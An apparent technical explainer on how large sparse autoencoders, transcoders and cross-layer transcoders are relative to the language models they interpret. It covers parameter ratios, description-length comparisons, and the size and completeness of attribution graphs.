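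Transcoders that write only to their own layer also exist for somewhat larger models. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders with 131,072 latents for the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Neuronpedia lists a transcoder with 163,840 latents for one layer of Qwen3-4B, or 64 per dimension of the model's width.

The main addition in 2026 is *Qwen-Scope*, a set of residual-stream SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen Team that covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The expansion factor is 16 for all five ordinary models, so the formula for standard blocks predicts that their SAEs have 16/6, or about 2.7, times as many parameters as the non-embedding network. The SAEs have between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many parameters as the whole model, including embeddings.

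The other two models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion on any one token. Its widest SAEs have 131,072 latents on each of 40 layers, totaling 21.5 billion parameters. That is 0.61 times the whole network and about 7 times the part that is active on a token. The first ratio is useful for comparing storage. The second is of limited use because different tokens use different experts, and the one SAE on each layer has to describe the results of all of them.

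### The ratios side by side

The parameter counts and ratios in this table are calculated from published dimensions, and the ratios are rounded to two significant figures. *Scaling with Collapse* gives the sizes of the Llama, Gemma 2 and smallest Qwen3 networks. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) gives 124 million for GPT-2. The sizes of the other networks are taken from their names. "Part replaced" means all the MLP layers for which the dictionary has a substitute. The row for Qwen3-4B is based on the assumption that every layer has a transcoder of the same width.

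| Dictionary | Network | Width, d | Latents × layers | Parameters | Ratio to part replaced | Ratio to whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | GPT-2 | 768 | 24,576 × 12 | 1.70 billion | 30 | 14 |
| CLT | Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 65,536 × 16 | 20.4 billion | 25 | 17 |
| CLT | Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 32,768 × 16 | 10.2 billion | 13 | 8.3 |
| CLT | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 × 26 | 14.2 billion | 8.6 | 5.5 |
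| CLT | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 98,000 × 26 | 85 billion | 51 | 33 |
| CLT | Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 20,000 × 28 | 8.9 billion | 34 | 15 |
| CLT | Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 20,000 × 28 | 17.8 billion | 17 | 10 |
| CLT | Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 524,288 in total | 3.5 billion | 50 | 13 |
| CLT | Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 524,288 in total | 8.8 billion | 14 | 8.8 |
| Transcoders | Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 163,840 × 36 | 30.2 billion | 11 | 7.5 |
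| Transcoders | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 × 32 | 34.4 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Skip transcoders | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 16,384 × 62 | 12.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Skip transcoders | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 262,144 × 62 | 177 billion | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| SAEs | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 × 26 | 1.96 billion | none | 0.75 |
| SAEs | Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 131,072 × 42 | 39.5 billion | none | 4.3 |
| SAEs | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 × 36 | 19.3 billion | none | 2.4 |
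| SAEs | Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 × 64 | 53.7 billion | none | 2.0 |
| SAEs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 × 40 | 21.5 billion | none | 0.61 |
| SAEs | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 262,144 × 62 | 175 billion | none | 6.5 |
| SAE | Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 1,048,576 × 1 | 11.3 billion | none | 0.42 |

Every CLT in the table is several times as large as its network. Even the one for Gemma 2 2B, with only seven latents per dimension, is 5.5 times as large. A set of SAEs with the same number of latents is 0.75 times the size of that network. The difference comes entirely from the CLT's additional writing directions.

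The CLTs with the most latents do not always have the highest ratios. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers but only 3,072 neurons per layer, so a CLT with 20,000 latents per layer has 34 times as many parameters as the model's MLPs. Qwen3-1.7B has the same depth and twice as many neurons per layer, so the ratio for the same number of latents is half as large. Researchers have trained open CLTs mostly on small models, where a given number of latents is large relative to the network, so these ratios may not hold for larger models.

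### Closed models

Some of the largest known dictionaries were trained on models whose dimensions are secret. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic researchers trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model has 10 million latents, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million.

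None of these counts can be turned into a ratio, because the model widths are undisclosed. Each latent of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE has two directions, so the dictionary has 68 billion parameters for every thousand dimensions of model width, but the ratio can't be calculated without the width and the size of the network. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the number of layers is also undisclosed, so even the number of writing directions is unknown.

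A rough bound is possible for the 18-layer model. Its CLT has about 100 million × d parameters, where d is the model's width, and replaces 17 MLP layers. If each layer has 12d² parameters, as in a gated MLP with four neurons per dimension, the ratio is 100,000,000/(17 × 12d), or about 490,000/d. At a width of 10,000, the CLT would be 49 times the size of the MLPs, and the ratio would be higher for a narrower model. The CLT is almost certainly much larger than the MLPs it replaces, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the actual ratio.

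### One dictionary, several sizes

How large a dictionary seems depends on what it is compared with. The million-latent SAE for Gemma 3 27B has 195 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. Its 11.3 billion parameters are 27 times the roughly 413 million in an average layer of the network, but only 0.42 times the number in the whole model.

The low figure compares the parameters of one layer's SAE with those of all 62 layers. If every layer had an SAE of this width, the SAEs would have 699 billion parameters in total, 26 times as many as the whole model. Comparing one SAE with its own layer gives nearly the same ratio as comparing all the SAEs with the whole model.

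This mismatch grows with the size of the network. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, but does not give the number of latents. At that model's width of 7,168, a million latents would make a dictionary of 15 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the network. A million-latent SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B has only 4.8 billion parameters, but that is 1.9 times the whole network. Relative to its network, the Kimi K2 dictionary would be more than a hundred times smaller, although it would have three times as many parameters and would also describe only one layer.

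## How to turn counts into bits and test whether activations are compressed

A size ratio compares two lists of numbers. It equals a ratio of description lengths only if the numbers in both lists need the same number of bits each. The GPT-2 CLT has 13.7 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If it still worked with its parameters rounded to 2 bits, while the network needed 8, it would be only 3.4 times as long in bits. (The 2 and the 8 are invented for illustration.)

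### How many bits a parameter holds

The storage format sets an upper limit on the information in a network's parameters. GPT-2's 124 million parameters take up 4.0 billion bits at 32 bits each and about 1.0 billion at 8 bits. Networks often still work after such rounding, so the format is a poor guide to how much information they contain.

A better guide is how much a network can memorise when there is no pattern to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, each sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. A trained model's predictions can be used to encode the training sequences in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised.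 As the dataset grew, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits did not increase how much the model could memorise.

Estimates of bits per parameter vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as a range of 2 to 4 bits, where the lower end comes from an experiment on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies a similar test with random labels to another family of transformers and reports 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tests adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for an existing model, and reports 2.00 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound, partly because the method doesn't count sequences that the adapter has only partly learned.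 None of these experiments involved a sparse dictionary, so the right figure for an SAE or a CLT could lie outside the range.

Capacity also differs from the number of bits needed to send a particular network. A network that has memorised 3.6 bits per parameter takes at least that many bits to send without losing some of what it memorised, but a network trained on text may contain less. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a two-part code for networks. The sender only has to identify a region of parameter settings that all give nearly the same predictions. The larger this region is, as a fraction of all possible settings, the fewer bits it takes to identify. A parameter needs few digits if it can change a lot without affecting the predictions, and none if it has no effect.

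The number of bits needed to encode a model's parameters grows as λ log n, where n is the number of data points and λ is called the learning coefficient. In a model without redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much lower in a neural network. Urdshals and colleagues found that, in language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with a higher estimated λ could generally withstand less compression.

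Some of the redundancy in a dictionary is easy to calculate. Reordering the latents doesn't change what the dictionary does, and neither does doubling a latent's decoder vector while halving its activations. For an SAE with 25,000 latents on GPT-2, the decoder takes 154 million bits at 8 bits per parameter. Removing both redundancies would save about half a million of those bits, or 0.3%, so any large saving has to come from tolerating some error.

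### A code for each token

The second part of the message, after the decoder, encodes each token's active latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues give an upper bound of L0(B + log₂ D) bits per token for this part, where B is the precision of one latent's value in bits and D is the number of latents. Each of the L0 active latents needs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits for an index that identifies it among the D latents.

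Their example is an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, released by Joseph Bloom (2024) in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It has about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They assume 8-bit values and drop the sign bit, since a latent's value is never negative, which leaves B = 7. The code is then

65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) = 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits per token.

Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, almost four times as many. Raw activations can be negative, so each should keep its sign bit, which would bring the total to 6,144 bits.

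In this formula, extra width adds few bits. Doubling the number of latents adds one bit to each index, or 65 bits per token, about as much as making three more latents active. Mencattini and colleagues measure code length by the number of active latents, so extra width adds nothing to it in their framework.

The bound is also loose. The receiver adds up the active latents, so their order doesn't matter, and specifying which 65 of the 25,000 are active takes 648 bits instead of 950. That shortens the code to 1,103 bits. Giving shorter indices to the latents that are active most often would save more.

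### The one-hot case

For contrast, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary so wide that only one latent is ever active. It has a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so D is 50,257¹²⁸. They give the length of its code as 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives

1 × (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257) = 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits.

The printed figure is seven times 1,999, so they multiplied by B where the formula adds it.

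With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but the one-hot code is less than half as long as the raw activations, not more than twice as long as it first seemed. Code length alone is therefore a weak argument against extreme width. The strongest argument is that the decoder, which the formula leaves out, would need about 10⁶⁰² rows.

### When the decoder pays for itself

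For the ordinary SAE, the cost of the decoder is easy to include. It has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, ignoring biases, which take up 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. Every token saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits compared with the raw activations, so the decoder pays for itself after

153,600,000 / 3,971 ≈ 39,000 tokens.

That is about the length of a short novel. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens, over which the decoder adds only half a bit per token. The number of bits assigned to each parameter makes little practical difference. The break-even point is about 155,000 tokens at 32 bits per parameter and about 17,000 at 3.6 bits.

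*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts ½ log₂ N bits for each free parameter when the dictionary is used for N tokens. This is a standard choice because more data justifies more precise parameters. At 39,000 tokens, it comes to 7.6 bits per parameter, close to the 8 assumed here.

Measured against raw activations, then, the size of this dictionary is hardly an obstacle.

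### Sending the network instead

Raw activations are an easy standard to beat, though, because GPT-2 computes them all from the text. A sender could transmit the network's weights once and then only the text, and the receiver would run the network to get the activations. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 992 million bits, and each token takes log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits. This table compares the calculated lengths of the three messages, in millions of bits.

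| Tokens | Raw activations | SAE decoder and codes | Weights and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 54 | 168 | 992 |
| 39,000 | 210 | 208 | 993 |
| 600,000 | 3,226 | 997 | 1,001 |
| 300 million | 1,612,800 | 421,654 | 5,677 |

The message containing the weights and text is shorter than the SAE message after roughly 600,000 tokens. For the number of tokens in Bloom's training run, the SAE message is 74 times as long. The sender could shorten the message with the weights and text further by leaving out the layers above the SAE, or by using GPT-2's predictions to compress the text. Bloom reports a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2, which corresponds to about 4.8 bits per token.

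The one-hot dictionary does nearly the same thing. Its 1,999-bit index is the text of a whole sequence, sent again for every token in that sequence.

The size of the dictionary does matter in this comparison, because one copy of the network gives the activations at every layer, whereas an SAE describes only one place. Bloom trained SAEs at 12 places in GPT-2's residual stream. Their decoders have about 230 million numbers in total, nearly twice as many as the network, and their L0 values add up to 505, so the code takes about 10,900 bits per token. Even for a single token, a message describing all 12 places with SAEs would be longer than one containing the network's weights and the text, and the gap would grow with each additional token.

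### Parts that can be understood separately

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not discuss this rival, but they would probably object that it violates independent additivity, their condition that the explanation of several active latents together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each. Without this condition, a reader would have to learn how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs. A linear decoder satisfies the condition because each active latent adds its own vector regardless of which others are active. GPT-2 does not, because the effect of one token on the activations depends on the tokens before it. In the blog version of their paper, they accept that powerful nonlinear autoencoders could compress activations further, but expect that nobody could interpret the resulting codes one value at a time.

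This reply is reasonable, since a researcher has the weights and a text before starting to explain anything. But it narrows the claim, because the SAE would then be short only among descriptions of the activations that have separable parts.

The condition is also too weak to pick out the explanations people want. The paper treats raw activations as satisfying it, because a vector is the sum of its coordinates, but also describes them as entangled and therefore uninterpretable. So an explanation can satisfy the condition without having interpretable parts, and counting bits doesn't measure whether they are interpretable.

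Independent additivity allows some decoders that are more elaborate than an SAE's. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for birds can be active only when a latent for animals is, so the sender needs to report on the bird latent only when the animal latent is active. This always saves bits, but sometimes very few. If animals come up on 10% of tokens and half of those animals are birds, the number of bits needed to say which latents are active falls from 0.573 to 0.569 per token.

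### Charging for what the SAE misses

A more serious problem with the fourfold saving is that the SAE's code is lossy. Its reconstructions explain about 93% of the variance in the activations, and when they replace the original activations, GPT-2's loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with raw activations "slightly unfair".

The comparison may be more than slightly unfair. Suppose the sender of the raw activations could make errors as large as the SAE's. According to information theory, describing a normally distributed number with variance σ² to within an average squared error of δ takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits. Bloom's exact figure is 92.57% of variance explained, so the permitted error is 7.43% of the variance, and each number takes 1.88 bits. All 768 numbers take 1,440 bits, against 1,405 for the SAE.

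Almost all of the saving therefore comes from the SAE's larger errors. Both figures are upper bounds. The SAE's falls to 1,103 if the order of the latents is ignored. The other assumes that the variance is spread evenly over all directions, and falls if it is concentrated in some of them, though simple rounding would not quite reach this theoretical limit. The GPT-2 example doesn't settle which code is shorter in practice, which would have to be measured.

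The alternative is to charge the SAE for what it misses. Fel and colleagues do this with four terms for each activation vector:

total = log₂ C(G, k) + code + residual + dictionary/N.

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which k of G units are active, ignoring order. The second is the number needed for their values. The third is the number needed for the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, to within the chosen error, and the last is each vector's share of the bits for the dictionary. Reducing the GPT-2 SAE's error from 7.43% to 1% would add at most ½ log₂ 7.43 × 768 ≈ 1,110 bits, for a total of about 2,515. Raw activations with an error of 1% need at most 2,551 bits, so the two totals are about as close as before.

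The permitted error should depend on what the activations are for. Fel and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of activations in DINOv3, a network that processes images. Performance at classifying images and dividing them into regions barely fell until the activations retained only 80% of their variance, but estimating depth required about 90%. With the error set at 20%, they compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, so an ordinary SAE is not always the shortest option, even among linear decoders. They did not include coarsely rounded raw activations in the comparison, so it remains unclear whether either kind of dictionary would give a shorter description than those.

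### When variance explained is misleading

The percentage of variance explained can also hide large errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance at a middle layer of GPT-2 lies along a single direction, because of a few extremely large values. Encoding each token as one number, its position along that direction, would therefore explain 97% of the variance. Their SAEs for that layer explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed about 14% of the variance outside that direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 99.96% and 33%.

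Only some SAE developers rescale or remove these extreme activations, so percentages for different dictionaries may not be comparable. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, the median error outside the dominant direction was 99 times the reported error, but the two nearly matched once Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme activations. A description-length comparison should therefore set a separate permitted error for directions other than the dominant one.

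Delisle and Tan did find one advantage for sparse codes. With 64 numbers per token, their SAEs had lower error than principal component analysis (PCA), which describes every vector by its position along the same few directions. But each number in an SAE's code also needs an index to show which latent it belongs to. Their GPT-2 SAE has 3,072 latents, so 64 numbers of 7 bits each, plus their indices, take about 1,190 bits. PCA with fixed directions needs no indices, so it could use the same number of bits for about 148 numbers of 8 bits each. Comparing the two with an equal count of numbers therefore favours the SAE.

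### Choosing a width on handwritten digits

If several SAEs have the same error, their codes can be compared without counting the bits needed to encode the residual. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this to choose a dictionary width for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with various widths and L0 values and selected settings that gave the same mean squared error on test images, with a target of 0.0150. They then rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits, which raised the error by only about 0.0001. They used the frequency of each rounded value to calculate each latent's entropy, the average number of bits an ideal code would need for it. They chose the SAE with the lowest total entropy.

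The results fell into three regimes:

- Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long codes because they had to send so many values. Their latents were small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, dense patterns like those that PCA finds.
- Very wide SAEs with few active latents also had long codes, because identifying the active latents took more bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset.
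- The shortest code came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose latents were longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

Ayonrinde and colleagues identify the winner by its position on a plot of description length against L0 and do not state its number of latents in the text. They also noticed that latents that never activated became more common from about the width where description length started to rise, but they did not test this systematically.

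Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the widest dictionaries, which had mostly memorised digits. The experiment and the paper's toy model of feature splitting both give some support to description length as a guide to width. However, the experiment was small, and its SAEs encoded images rather than a network's activations. The judgement that strokes are the better units is also based only on inspecting a sample of latents.

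The calculation also counts only the codes, assuming there is enough data to make the decoder's share of the bits negligible. That is doubtful for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Every additional 1,000 latents adds 784,000 numbers to the decoder, or about 65 bits per training image at 5 bits per number. With one latent per training image, the decoder would contain as many numbers as the training set has pixels. Including the decoder would make the wide SAEs look even worse, and could move the optimum to a narrower dictionary than the one selected in the experiment.

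## How to measure the size of an explanation for one prompt

An attribution graph shows very little of the dictionary used to build it. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 are active on each token. A 20-token prompt therefore involves at most about 1,760 latents, less than 0.02% of the total. The relevant size for explaining one answer is that of the graph, plus whatever else the reader needs to understand it.

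### From a dictionary to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in six steps.

1. They run the prompt through the original network and record the input and output of every MLP layer, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors.
2. The CLT's encoders compute the latents. Each latent that is active on a token becomes a node, and the inactive ones drop out. The prompt's tokens and the likeliest next tokens are also nodes.
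3. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. One latent's effect on the input of another is then proportional to its own value.
4. For every layer and token, they add an error node, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's prediction. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the dictionary accounts for them.
5. They compute the edges. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight a × w, where a is the value of s, and w adds up all the routes from the writing directions of s to the reading direction of t. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold.
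6. They prune the graph.

Pruning requires a measure of each node's importance. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights, A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's influence on every other along paths of any length. They keep the top nodes that together have about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the top edges that together have about 98% of the remaining influence.

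### How large the graph is

Before pruning, the graph is far too large to read. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active latents per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700, which form 11 million pairs. Many pairs have no edge, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues report that short prompts can produce millions of edges.

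The default pruning leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. It lowers completeness, a score for how much of the computation the latents account for, by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The paper gives results at four settings for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
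|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the explanation from 236 nodes to 27 lowers its completeness by a third. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, so a node count means little without its threshold and completeness score.

How much pruning shrinks a graph also depends on the network. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, pruning reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of 10. Some graphs are incomplete even before pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential latents, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

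The dictionary's L0 is a poor substitute for the size of the graph. In their joint report on circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues compared dictionaries trained to different levels of sparsity and then pruned to different degrees. For a given final size, the best graphs came from dictionaries whose L0 was 5 to 10 times the number of active latents the researchers wanted to keep.

A rough calculation gives the size of a graph in bits. Suppose a pruned graph for a 20-token prompt has 300 nodes and 20,000 edges. Each node needs 23 bits to identify one of 10 million latents, 4 for the token and 7 for the value, or about 10,000 bits for all the nodes. Each edge needs 16 bits to identify its two ends and 8 for its weight, or about 490,000 bits for all the edges. The total is about 500,000 bits. The CLT, at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 800 million bits for each dimension of the model's width.

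However, the graph adds no information for anyone who has the network, the CLT and the prompt, because they can compute it from those. Its 500,000 bits measure how much a person has to read to take in the whole graph.

### How much of the computation it covers

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from latents rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes.

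The replacement score is stricter than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of every node's input comes from error nodes, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence that arrives through five steps is free of errors.

Draye and colleagues report completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. For the much larger Qwen3-8B, *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average completeness of 0.90 and an average replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders that had the same number of latents, using one prompt on the 18-layer model. Completeness was similar, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the transcoders, but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the transcoders.

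More active latents can raise these scores even when the dictionary is worse. Of the four CLTs compared in *Cross-Layer TopK*, the one with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. It also had 452 active latents per token, while the others had 289 to 360. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that, in the extreme case, a graph that includes all the MLPs' own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 without any dictionary.

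A dictionary is therefore useful only if it achieves a given score with fewer units, and the evidence on this is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but transcoders trained with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents, did not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses only neurons to repeat a case study from the research on CLTs and gets similar results, so a small graph does not always require a large dictionary.

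### Running the replacement model without corrections

A graph always leads to the network's real output because the error nodes supply whatever the latents miss. A harder test is to run the replacement model without error nodes. In this test, the 18-layer model's largest CLT predicted the same top next token as the original model about 50% of the time.

For that comparison, Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random from a public collection of text and kept those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removes tokens that are easy to guess, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also removes all the original model's mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure whether the replacement model would make the same ones.

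Bringing a replacement model's predictions closer to the original's does not necessarily improve the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further for this purpose. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What the reader needs besides the graph

A node in the graph has only an index number until someone works out what its latent responds to. Hanna and colleagues explain that researchers do this by computing the latents' activations over a large text dataset and looking at the passages where each one is most active. They have to do this only once per dictionary, and a reader needs labels only for the latents in the graph. But the labels can be wrong, even for addition, where researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one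 latent represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues also group latents by hand. In one prompt, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. They found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) counts this human effort, which each new prompt requires, in addition to the resources used to train the transcoder. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and counts only influence that passes through grouped latents, which tests the final diagram more fairly than a score for the full graph does. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams, which often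 leave out necessary but uninteresting latents.

The graph omits some parts of the computation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Neuronpedia now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include units for attention, but those units come from a second dictionary, so the more complete explanation needs more parameters.

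Error nodes can also hide the important part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Inactive latents can matter too. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. When Haiku invents an answer, the reason may be that these latents were inactive, but the graph shows only active latents.

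A graph covers one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces" and distinguish them from general algorithms. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general.

### One latent for every prompt

A one-hot cross-layer transcoder (CLT), with one latent per possible prompt, each storing the exact MLP outputs for that prompt, would make every graph tiny. Each graph would show only the prompt activating its latent and that latent producing the answer. With one active latent and no error, both scores would be perfect, but the reader would learn only that the network gives this answer to this prompt.

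A small number of active units proves little by itself. This is also true for methods that split the network's own weights into parts and count the active ones. It also matters whether the same units reappear on other prompts.

Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but larger ones seem to move towards it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew.

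Addition gives a rough measure of how much latents are reused across problems. Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 latents in the 18-layer model that are prominent on problems adding two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such problems, so this is less than a third of the number needed for one latent per problem, but far more than a general rule for addition should require. The network may have such a rule, since Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The graphs, however, show latents that work like entries in a look-up table.

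### Graphs that are short because they skip steps

CLTs produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Some of this shortening is harmless. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen, and the CLT replaces them with latents at the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other. If the network really works that way, the CLT's graph is shorter because it wrongly omits these interactions.

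Training can encourage this kind of error because it penalises active latents but adds little penalty when an active latent writes to more layers. If a CLT has a fixed number of active latents, the extra writing directions add no penalty. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's writing directions. Writing equally strongly to nine layers instead of one makes this vector only three times as long, so the penalty is at most three times as large, whereas using nine separate latents would make it nine times as large. A CLT can therefore reduce its penalty by computing a later layer's output directly from an early layer, without the steps in between.

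In a small example, a two-layer network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer outputs 1 if both pairs differ. An accurate dictionary needs four latents at the first layer, one for each way a pair can differ, and one at the second. On average over the 16 possible inputs, 1.25 of these five latents are active.

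A CLT could instead have 12 latents at the first layer, one for each input where at least one pair differs, and each could write the correct output for both layers. The reconstruction would still be perfect, with an average of 0.75 active latents. This larger dictionary has a lower L0 and a shorter graph, but it omits the step in which the second layer uses the first layer's results. Researchers who built such a network by hand and trained a CLT on it found that the CLT skipped this step, reproducing both layers' outputs without ever activating a latent at the second layer.

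The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody knows their true steps. The CLT in *Cross-Layer TopK* uses 13.8 latents per token at the third layer of Qwen3-8B but only 0.9 at the last, even though the third layer is easy to reconstruct. This fits the idea that early latents help reconstruct later layers, but it does not show that any step is missing. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron of the network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not match the original computation.

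A more direct test is to make the same change inside the network and its local replacement model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were similar in direction one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over further layers. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones.

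## How to tell necessary size from waste

A dictionary may be large because the network computes a great many features, or because training produced latents that the dictionary could do without. Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model, so nobody can check a dictionary's width against it. But theory puts an upper limit on that number, and several tests can find surplus latents.

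### How many features a network can compute

A vector can store far more features than it has dimensions, but computing new features is harder. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many outputs at once, where each output is the logical AND of two input features that are either present or absent, such as "in French" and "a question". They proved that computing m′ of these outputs takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters.

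The proof counts functions. With a fixed architecture, only the parameters determine which function a network computes, so different functions need different parameter settings. Suppose a network has to deliver three particular ANDs at three numbered outputs. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign the ANDs to the outputs, and anyone can tell the six functions apart by switching on each pair of inputs in turn and seeing which output responds. The parameters therefore need at least six settings, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. For m′ ANDs, there are m′! orders, so the parameters need at least

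log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′ bits.

For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits.

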